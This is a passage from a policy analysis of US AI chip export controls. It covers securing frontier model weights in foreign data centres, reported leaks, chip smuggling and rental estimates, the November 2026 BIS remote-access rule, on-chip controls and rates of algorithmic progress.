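By contrast, BIS (2026) says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Suppliers must find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, WilmerHale notes, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. American-owned sites in the five newly restricted countries don't need a licence if the supplier reports each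 month on the chips and their destination.

The January 2026 rule on certain chips for China also focuses on customers. It requires chip buyers to screen their customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

These checks cover who uses the chips, so a data centre could pass all of them and still keep frontier weights on an unencrypted drive that any technician could remove. BIS can attach security conditions to individual licences, but since 19 November no published US export rule has set a general standard for protecting weights abroad. Developers' contracts with foreign operators may require more than the 2025 rule did.

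### Encryption on the chip

Companies can easily encrypt weights on a drive or during a transfer. Keeping them encrypted during use is harder, because a chip can't compute with encrypted weights at a practical speed, so they have to be decrypted somewhere while the model is running.

Encryption in use, or confidential computing, makes that place as small as possible. It works roughly as follows:

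1. The owner sends the weights to the data centre in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The chip produces a description of its hardware and software, signed with a secret number that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The owner checks the signature and the description, and sends the key only if both are as expected.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the data centre's staff and their software cannot read.

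Nvidia has offered a version of confidential computing since the H100. It can let a model run in a data center abroad without its operator being able to read the weights. If police seized the servers, the working copies in the chips' memory would disappear when the power went off. The model's owner in California could then refuse to send the decryption key again, leaving the police with encrypted files.

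Encryption in use protects better against a sudden raid than against a host that has time and its own laboratory. A government that controls the site can keep testing the equipment for months without anyone outside noticing. RAND's list of attacks includes defeating the hardware's physical security and extracting information that leaks from a running machine, though the experts disagreed especially strongly about how feasible the second attack was. The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

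### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model is a very large file, and a company can use that against a thief. If the file has size W and data can leave at rate r, stealing all of it takes

t = W / r.

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each is one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring it out takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second and 1,000 days at one gigabyte a day.

| Most data that can leave | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take a half-size copy |
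|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 5 days |
| 5.5 gigabytes a day | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 500 days |

A thief could halve the amount of data to copy by quantizing the model, which here means storing each weight with half as many bits, and accepting somewhat worse performance. Copies at several sites would also speed up the theft. If ten data centres each limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 100 days. A company that spreads a model around the world therefore needs a tighter limit at each site to get the same protection.

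The limit only has to make theft slower than the other ways of getting an equally capable model. In 2026, US government testers put leading Chinese open models roughly six to eight months behind the frontier. If the lag is eight months and the limit is about four gigabytes a day, a thief who starts on release day will finish at about the time an equivalent model becomes free to download. The company would also have months to notice the theft.

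A commercial model earns money by sending out answers, so a limit on outgoing data also limits its revenue. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so one gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens, or 250,000 answers of a thousand tokens each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a site limited to sending out one gigabyte a day would earn at most $2,500 a day from its answers, which is too little to justify building a billion-dollar data centre.

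This is why paragraph 15 is structured as it is. For a one-terabyte model, the paragraph's six-month test works out to about 5.5 gigabytes a day, or 1.4 million long answers. A busy commercial site would easily have exceeded that, so it would have had to send its answers through the narrow, reviewed interface and keep all other outgoing traffic low. The protection would then have depended on how well that interface distinguished answers from other data.

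A strict cap on outgoing data is more practical at a training site than at one that serves customers. The finished weights have to leave only once, and guards can carry them out on an encrypted drive. But when developers train one model across several buildings, the buildings exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run, so the cap has to apply around the whole group. That would be awkward if the UAE dispersed its campus as planned and wanted to train one model across the scattered sites.

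Limits on network connections do not stop somebody from walking out with a drive that holds the weights. To prevent that, companies need ordinary physical security, such as the controls RAND recommends on who may store or transfer weights and who may enter sensitive areas.

### Two-person access

Under a two-person rule, no employee can copy or move the weights alone. The system allows a copy or transfer only after one employee requests it and another approves it.

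Suppose 200 employees have access and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of agreeing to help a thief. The chance that at least one of them agrees is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. If the theft requires two willing employees, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. If the company also cuts the number of people with access to 20, it falls below half of one per cent. The starting figures are invented, but they show that a two-person rule works much better when few people have access.

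The calculation assumes that employees decide independently. If a host government gives two local employees the same order, the second approval adds no protection. The obvious remedy is to have one approver work in another country, so that local officials can compel only one of the two approvals. This adds some delay but has few other drawbacks. The system that enforces the rule must also be beyond local officials' control, or they could order a technician to switch it off.

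### What outsiders have taken so far

At least one leading model has certainly leaked. RAND counts possibly two such leaks, neither of them reversible. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began giving it to selected researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked.

A more recent case involved Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for customers. According to a Taiwanese news report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks detected unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026. At first it said it had found no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A second intrusion followed on 24 October, through a breach at an outside cloud supplier. On 10 November, the company confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete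 model weights. It did not say that the weights belonged to a frontier model. 林 links the incident to criminals who resell access to language models, but does not say who made the connection. If that is right, the motive was probably money.

The evidence is less direct for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that in spring 2026 a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into the model and shared it with colleagues. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as making websites, to avoid attracting attention. On this account, the group could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out once it knew who they were.

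IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. The accusation did not concern stolen weights.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a complete closed frontier model by a state, but that is only mildly reassuring. RAND says the most advanced attackers typically go undetected for years, and many of the security officials it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it without revealing the theft.

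In the known cases, the weak points were early users, a contractor and a supplier, all of which companies also have at home. Foreign governments and foreign buildings had little to do with these cases.

### Abroad or at home

Companies can probably protect weights abroad from amateurs and ordinary criminals now. The methods are familiar, and guards, audits and staff checks cost little compared with a $30 billion cluster. Protecting weights from crime syndicates and dishonest employees also looks achievable if operators apply something like the 2025 conditions and an outsider checks that they do. No published export rule now requires such conditions or outside checks.

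Nobody has shown that weights can be stored securely in any country against a determined attack by a leading state. RAND points to serious breaches at American intelligence agencies, nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft, and argues that the protection expected of critical infrastructure in the United States is not enough to keep out foreign states consistently. A company that moved its weights from Abu Dhabi to Virginia would still face Chinese hackers. SL5 would be expensive, and its isolated networks and slow, closely supervised access would also hinder research and sales.

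Storing weights at home clearly protects them better against seizure and the host country's law. An American company in Virginia can also expect help from American counter-intelligence, which it may not get in the Gulf. Britain or Japan may be nearly as good in these respects. The gap between home and foreign storage is widest in countries where the operator belongs to the ruling circle, as G42 does in Abu Dhabi. The most promising defences there are encrypting the weights while they are in use and requiring approval from someone in another country, but neither has yet been publicly shown to withstand a determined host government.

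Keeping the newest weights in the United States would slow responses to customers abroad only slightly. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, so sending a question and returning the answer takes perhaps a fifth of a second, while the model may take several seconds to write the answer. The political problem is larger, because the UAE is paying for clusters big enough to train and run the best models and is unlikely to be satisfied with last year's.

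## Chips beyond the reach of licences

Country quotas and security conditions apply only when a buyer asks for a licence. A Chinese developer that can't get one can buy smuggled chips, rent chips in another country, or use chips made in China. The size of each supply matters because controls on clusters can delay a rival only if it is short of chips.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers measure these supplies in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would perform as many 8-bit operations a second. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, so it overstates the usefulness of chips that are fast at arithmetic but hard to link together.

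*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

It reached the estimate in two ways. One began with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion or disappearance of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI discounted the weaker allegations and then allowed for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form,

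smuggled total ≈ A × r / d

where A is the alleged volume after case-by-case discounts, r the reliability of the reports (about 80 per cent) and d the share of smuggling that comes to light. If d is 25 per cent, Epoch AI's middle value, each alleged chip stands for 3.2 smuggled ones. At 80 per cent it stands for one, and at 10 per cent for eight. Nobody knows d. Epoch AI took its middle value partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

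The other method multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by their likely sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave a middle estimate of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods use some of the same press reports.

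Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have much more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates.

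Nvidia disagrees. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion in recent court cases at less than 0.5 per cent and called smuggling a "nonfactor". This figure differs from Epoch AI's partly because Nvidia was comparing court cases with the tens of millions of its chips in use elsewhere. Epoch AI also counts smuggling that never reached a court and compares the total with China's much smaller stock, which is the better comparison for judging an export control.

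Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a larger estimate from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. The article's figure of 1.5 million chips is that total divided by the power rating of a single B200. If SemiAnalysis meant the power needs of whole data centres, the number would be closer to 640,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, based on the ratio of chips to power that Humain expects in Saudi Arabia.

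### How servers disappear

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, together with a Taiwan sales executive and a contractor. According to the indictment, about $2.5 billion of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, and $510 million worth then went on to China. Epoch AI says prosecutors date that $510 million to April and May 2025 and believe that most of the company's servers ended up in China. The alleged scheme worked as follows:

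1. The Southeast Asian company ordered servers as if for its own use.
2. Brokers sent the real servers to China.
3. The defendants set out substitute servers and moved the identification labels onto them.
4. Auditors then found what looked like the right machines.

In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Allen described smugglers copying serial numbers in the same way before inspections. An inspector who only reads labels will miss this, but a check on electricity might have caught it. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, uses press reports to identify the buyer as a Bangkok firm whose servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

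The Supermicro charges are still allegations. A smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global and 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, has led to a plea deal.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-known suspect, but the case against it is weaker. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments say that the US investigation began in 2024, that Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for anything under US export control, which officials will normally refuse. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company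 linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that diversion took place. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. The Chinese technology group Alibaba says the listing of its Singapore subsidiary was a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

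The suspicion about Megaspeed rests largely on chips that seemed to be missing. According to Grunewald's summary of press reports, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but an audit by Nvidia in late 2025 found only about 86,000. Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, though it has not said how many were there. The missing chips account for about 111,000 of the H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, or nearly two fifths. Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China, but if Nvidia's later account is right, Epoch AI's middle estimate is probably somewhat high.

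### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad is simpler than smuggling them into China. For example, a company in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and installs them in Johor. An engineer in Shenzhen then logs in over the internet, trains a model and downloads the weights, without the chips ever entering China. Until November 2026, most lawyers and companies thought this was legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was Chinese.

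Megaspeed mainly did this kind of business, and its customers included Alibaba. Grunewald estimates that mainland China has received about 40,000 H200s under the relaxed licensing of the past year, and calculates that Megaspeed bought more than three times that many Nvidia chips.

The number of rented chips is harder to estimate, since overseas data centres don't have to disclose their customers. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that there are about 1.9 million H100 equivalents inside China, including the 660,000 smuggled ones. For the combined share to reach 45 to 50 per cent, Chinese companies would have to be renting another 320,000 to 540,000 abroad. This calculation is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines figures produced months apart by different people.

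For the US government, a rented chip is better than a smuggled one because the operator can close the customer's account and US officials can pressure the operator. But closing the account does not recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

### Chips made in China

US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could make at most about 200,000 advanced chips that year. They did not publish their method. Huawei's best chip at the time was roughly comparable to an H100, so this would be at most about 200,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100 equivalents into China the same year.

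However, Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese makers had 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022. The article appeared on a small news site, and market share is a poor measure of computing power when one maker's chips are much more powerful than another's. The shift towards Chinese makers is still believable.

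According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, US controls on chipmaking equipment make Chinese chips more expensive to manufacture in very large numbers, and the software for using them is unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips if they have to, at a higher cost.

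The gap may narrow soon. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, based on an AFP report. But the announcement gives little indication of how many of these chips Huawei can make.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS aimed its new rule mainly at rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China and other restricted countries, including their subsidiaries elsewhere.

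Suppose a data centre in Johor orders 2,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and plans to rent 300 of them to a company in Shenzhen. National Law Review (2026) puts a B300's total processing performance (TPP) at about 54,000. The Shenzhen company would therefore have access to about 16.2 million TPP, so the supplier would need a licence.

The operator can't escape the rule by putting 150 of the rented chips in Johor and 150 in Bangkok if the two sites work as one. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if only an internet connection links them. Renting to a Singaporean middleman doesn't help either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies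 models to one.

The supplier must get this information from the data centre's own customer checks, which it must be able to show to BIS. If the data centre refuses, that counts against the supplier unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. Whether this works depends on whether the records are accurate. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used dummy servers to fool auditors who inspected them in person, and a false statement of ownership is easier to produce.

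Malaysia is also one of the five added countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted. If an American company owns the Johor site, it files monthly reports instead of needing the country licence. WilmerHale notes that the American owner is not exempt from the rule on remote access, so the plan to rent 300 chips to Shenzhen would still need permission. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies.

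The rule applies to chips that are already abroad. If the Johor operator starts renting to Shenzhen in 2028, BIS will treat the change as a transfer that needs authorisation, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. After that they may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster.

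BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, whereas it will refuse most direct sales to China by default. It also exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict this exemption by requiring such operators to get a licence after 90 days.

BIS wants the host countries to help. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce may take measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two could expose a company that imports enough chips to use 100 megawatts but draws only five.

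### What 12 million TPP can do

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they supply

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations needs some 32,000 H100s, about 43 times the limit. A company that stayed just under the limit at one site would need more than ten years to finish the run.

The limit is even tighter for newer chips, because TPP overstates how fast a B300 is in training. National Law Review calculates that 223 B300s reach the limit, and in common training formats they do about as much work as 560 H100s.

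The rule therefore catches many activities well short of frontier training. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could do any of these:

| Activity | Rough output |
|---|---|
| Training a mid-sized model | 100 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens in 90 days |
| Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model | 100 million tokens in about half an hour |
| Answering questions with a trillion-weight model | 13 million thousand-token answers a day |

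The figure for answers is optimistic, because chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory when they run a model than when they train one. Even at a quarter of that output, the rule would cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore to run a popular chatbot for Indonesian shoppers. It could also cover a drug company's research or a film studio's video generator.

Without such a low limit, a developer could rent a few thousand chips in each of several countries, and combining them takes less work the closer each share is to a full cluster. The low limit also matters because chips that run a chatbot can run thousands of copies of a hacking agent. But officials will review many applications to run chatbots for each attempt to train a frontier model, and BIS has not said how it will tell them apart.

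For some customers, the rule's limit on location matters more than its limit on size. According to National Law Review, the rule does not by its terms cover renting chips in a US data centre, because those chips have not left the country. A Shenzhen company that rents 40,000 chips in Virginia would therefore be outside the rule. American officials could watch and stop such a customer far more easily than one in Johor, if someone told them about it.

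### The doubt over BIS's power

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls", which is reasonable for new shipments. Export law has long required licences for goods that the seller knows will go to a forbidden use. A supplier that ships 2,000 chips to Johor is exporting goods, and BIS is adding one more forbidden use to its list.

The case for requiring a licence is harder to make for chips that arrived years ago. When the Johor operator takes on a customer in Shenzhen, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so BIS has to treat taking on the customer as a "transfer". WilmerHale observes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, or define the "significant" amount of computing power that would require an existing operator to apply. BIS's earlier advice on cloud services adds to the doubt, and Congress has still not passed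 the Remote Access Security Act.

BIS also claims that some of this renting was never legal. A rule from October 2023 required a licence to send chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says those words always covered a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster says several of BIS's statements about past arrangements can be contested. A company that relied on the earlier advice in good faith has an obvious defence.

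The operator in Johor may comply anyway. It needs Nvidia's next chips to keep its customers, and BIS can refuse to license them, regardless of how a court eventually rules on the chips the operator already has. The threat of refusal is weakest against a company set up to make one large purchase and disappear.

### Controls built into the chip

Paperwork showing where a chip is and who is using it can be falsified, so some researchers and legislators want evidence from the chip itself. Location is the simplest case. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and how long the reply took.

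Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two thirds of the speed of light. If the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 km/s × t / 2.

A chip that replies over fibre to a signal from Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply. Radio links are faster than fibre, but even at the full speed of light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

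A fast reply to the test proves that the chip is near, unless someone has extracted its key. In that case, they could leave a small device in Johor that uses the key to reply, and ship the chip to Shenzhen. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip may be in China or the network may be busy.

Other proposals would control what the chip does:

- **Usage limits.** The chip works only while it holds a signed permit for a certain time or number of operations. A smuggled chip stops when the permit runs out, even with no internet connection.
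- **Remote disabling.** The manufacturer or a government sends a signal that switches the chip off. A smuggler can avoid this by keeping the chip offline.
- **Approved chips only.** The owner of a model encrypts its weights and releases the key only to chips on an approved list. This does nothing once somebody has an unencrypted copy, and it is irrelevant to weights that anyone can download.

None of this is in general use. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. The November rule relies on customer records instead. Nvidia has confirmed it is working on a tool that could locate its chips, but Tom's Hardware reported in autumn 2026 that the company had not released it.

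The same article shows the limits of ordinary software. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 banned B300s in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom because an Nvidia program for monitoring server health was visible from outside. Lava could tell whose network the chips were on but not where they were, and an operator who wanted to hide them could have set a password.

#### Tampering

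Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more ambitious design than location checks. A separate security processor beside each AI chip would enforce rules on how the chip is used. They are optimistic about the design, given enough time, but list several ways to defeat it. An attacker could compromise the factory, or alter chips at a secret site or inside a known data centre.

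An attacker would have to alter tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model secretly. Fine-tuning a frontier model takes only a few altered chips, and copying its weights out of the protected system may take only one.

The difference shows up in their plan for inspections. If inspectors pull apart a random fraction p of all chips, and an attacker has slipped in n altered ones, the chance of finding at least one is

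1 − (1 − p)^n.

If inspectors check one chip in a thousand at random, they have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips but only a 1 per cent chance of detecting a batch of ten. On-chip controls are therefore much better suited to stopping a rival from assembling a training cluster than to stopping a thief who needs only a few chips to run one stolen model.

#### Trust and abuse

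A foreign buyer has to trust that the security processor does only what its maker claims. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest open designs that every country can examine, or two security processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, with the chip working only if both authorise it. In their illustration, doubling the parts might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the device's cost. Using two processors would also require the United States and China to cooperate, and a country that expected that much cooperation would have less need of the processors.

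A mechanism that can switch off smuggled chips could also switch off the chips in an ally's hospital. President Macron objected to an American "switch" after the June 2026 directive, and he would be unlikely to welcome one in every French data centre. Criminals who stole the signing keys could also shut chips down. Aarne and Petrie would require several parties to approve any change to the rules, which would make abuse harder but slow an emergency shutdown.

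Location checks avoid most of this objection because they only report where a chip is and leave it running. That makes them easier for allies to accept, but it also means someone else has to act on the results.

#### Chips already sold

By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped about seven million chips of its two latest generations, according to company disclosures used in Epoch AI's methodology. New hardware features can't be added to these chips. Software might add location checks to some of them, but only if the operator installs it.

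Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China, enough to fill twenty clusters of 32,000. Requiring every chip sold from now on to report its location would not affect those clusters. They would matter less each year as frontier training runs grew, and chips fail after years of heavy use. But an old cluster is still good enough for a fixed capability, such as a working attack tool.

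### Have the restrictions slowed Chinese developers?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to using less training compute than the leading closed models. A company that is behind has reason to blame its equipment, but DeepSeek was also admitting a weakness in its product to customers.

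The prices buyers pay are better evidence. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would have little reason to pay that much, and risk losing the shipment, if Chinese chips worked as well. At those prices, a developer gets only half to two thirds as much computing power as an American rival with the same budget.

The total stock also looks small. Epoch AI puts the smuggled chips at about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which brings China's whole stock to around 9 per cent. The smuggled chips alone provide computing power comparable to what one American developer, xAI, had at the time.

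However, Beijing caused some of the shortage itself. Chinese buyers had spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 before the US restricted it in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted imports. The H200 has also sold poorly, because of both American conditions and Chinese reluctance. The January 2026 rule, as published in the Federal Register, lets China and Macau receive up to half as many of a given chip as US customers do, and 40,000 H200s is far below that limit.

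The models show a smaller gap than the chips would suggest. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's computing power, and the compute used in frontier training grows fourfold a year. On hardware alone it would be

ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

behind. US government testers have put leading Chinese models about six to eight months behind. The growth rate and the ratio are assumptions, but other plausible values also give more than eight months. Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference, whether through more efficient training, copying from American models or access to more chips than anyone has counted.

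Some of the best-known companies have reportedly used banned chips inside China. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing a model on thousands of banned chips that had been taken apart abroad and brought into the country. DeepSeek did not respond to AFP's request for comment. Grunewald says financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If these reports are true, the companies the controls most needed to stop still got the chips, but late and at a high price.

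Analysts interviewed by AFP tended to agree. Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, said Chinese companies were still training on leading Nvidia chips. Poe Zhao, who founded the publication Hello China Tech, said Nvidia's chips made top-level work faster and easier but were no longer the only way to do it. He saw cost as the open question, because training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering.

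This evidence suggests that the restrictions delay Chinese developers by months, probably not years, and raise their costs throughout. Nobody can observe what these developers would have built with unlimited chips, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The restrictions probably limit how widely Chinese companies can use a model more than they limit whether those companies can train it, because training takes a cluster for a few months, while serving the model requires chips every day.

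Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the restrictions also speed up the development of Chinese rivals. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market is consistent with his claim. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls began in October 2022 and would have funded one anyway. The controls added a guaranteed group of customers, since developers who would have chosen Nvidia had to use Huawei's chips and help fix the software. If Huawei can make enough of the chip it has promised for early 2027, Chinese developers will have less need for data centres in Johor or smuggled chips, and BIS cannot stop a Chinese factory from selling to a Chinese customer by withholding a licence.

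## Reaching the capability without the weights or a large cluster

Limits on chips matter less if a developer can produce a dangerous capability on a small cluster. The case for controls assumes that nobody can do this soon, but there are several reasons to doubt that. Training gets cheaper every year, and developers can also train on the answers of another developer's model. They can split the training of one model across scattered sites, and some worrying models were small to begin with.

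### How fast training gets cheaper

A developer can usually match last year's model with less computing, because researchers keep finding better methods and better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train today will take 3 × 10^25 in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

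The figure of about 3x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. They fitted a formula to separate the effect of bigger training runs from the effect of better methods. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8x reduction each year. The margin of error is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase on ordinary text, so it misses improvements in later stages such as training a model to reason.

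*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3x, but from what customers pay to run models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Competition and cheaper hardware caused part of that fall, so the estimate uses only open models and divides out the fall in hardware prices. Running a model and training one are different costs, so the agreement between the two figures only mildly supports either.

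A higher estimate of 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale and fitted

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the amount that extra compute helps, and b the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). They measured k on three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly Δb of 0.297, the factor is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

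The result is very sensitive to k. The three Llama families give 4x, 5x and 20x, and with statistical error the range is from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

The highest estimates measure catch-up, or how quickly developers can match a level that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, the paper identifies the smallest training run that had reached that score by each date and measures how quickly that minimum fell. The median rate of decline across scores is 16x a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60x. Estimates for individual scores range from 2x to 30,000x, and some are based on only two or three models.

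After a reader objected that the result depended on large, inefficient models that are easy to overtake, such as xAI's Grok 3, the author removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model and still got 16x and 44x. A better objection is that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes small new models look more capable than they are. MIRI gives the author's overall guess as 20x, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x. Epoch AI's best guess, which covers all stages of training, is 10x, with a range of 2x to 50x.

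Catch-up is the right measure for a control meant to stop a capability from spreading, since a follower only has to match what exists. Benchmark tuning probably inflates the published catch-up figures somewhat, but 3x looks too low because it leaves out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

### From efficiency to delay

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 10^26 operations and it turns out to have some dangerous capability. Another developer can manage only 2 × 10^24 operations, about what 750 H100s do in eleven weeks. That is roughly the amount of computing power at which the November 2026 remote-access rule applies. The compute requirement has to fall fiftyfold before this developer can match the model. If it falls by a factor r each year, that takes

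t = ln 50 / ln r

years. The table also shows the wait for a group with a single server of eight H100s, which could do about 10^23 operations in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 2 × 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 6x | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 16x | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 60x | 1.0 | 1.7 |

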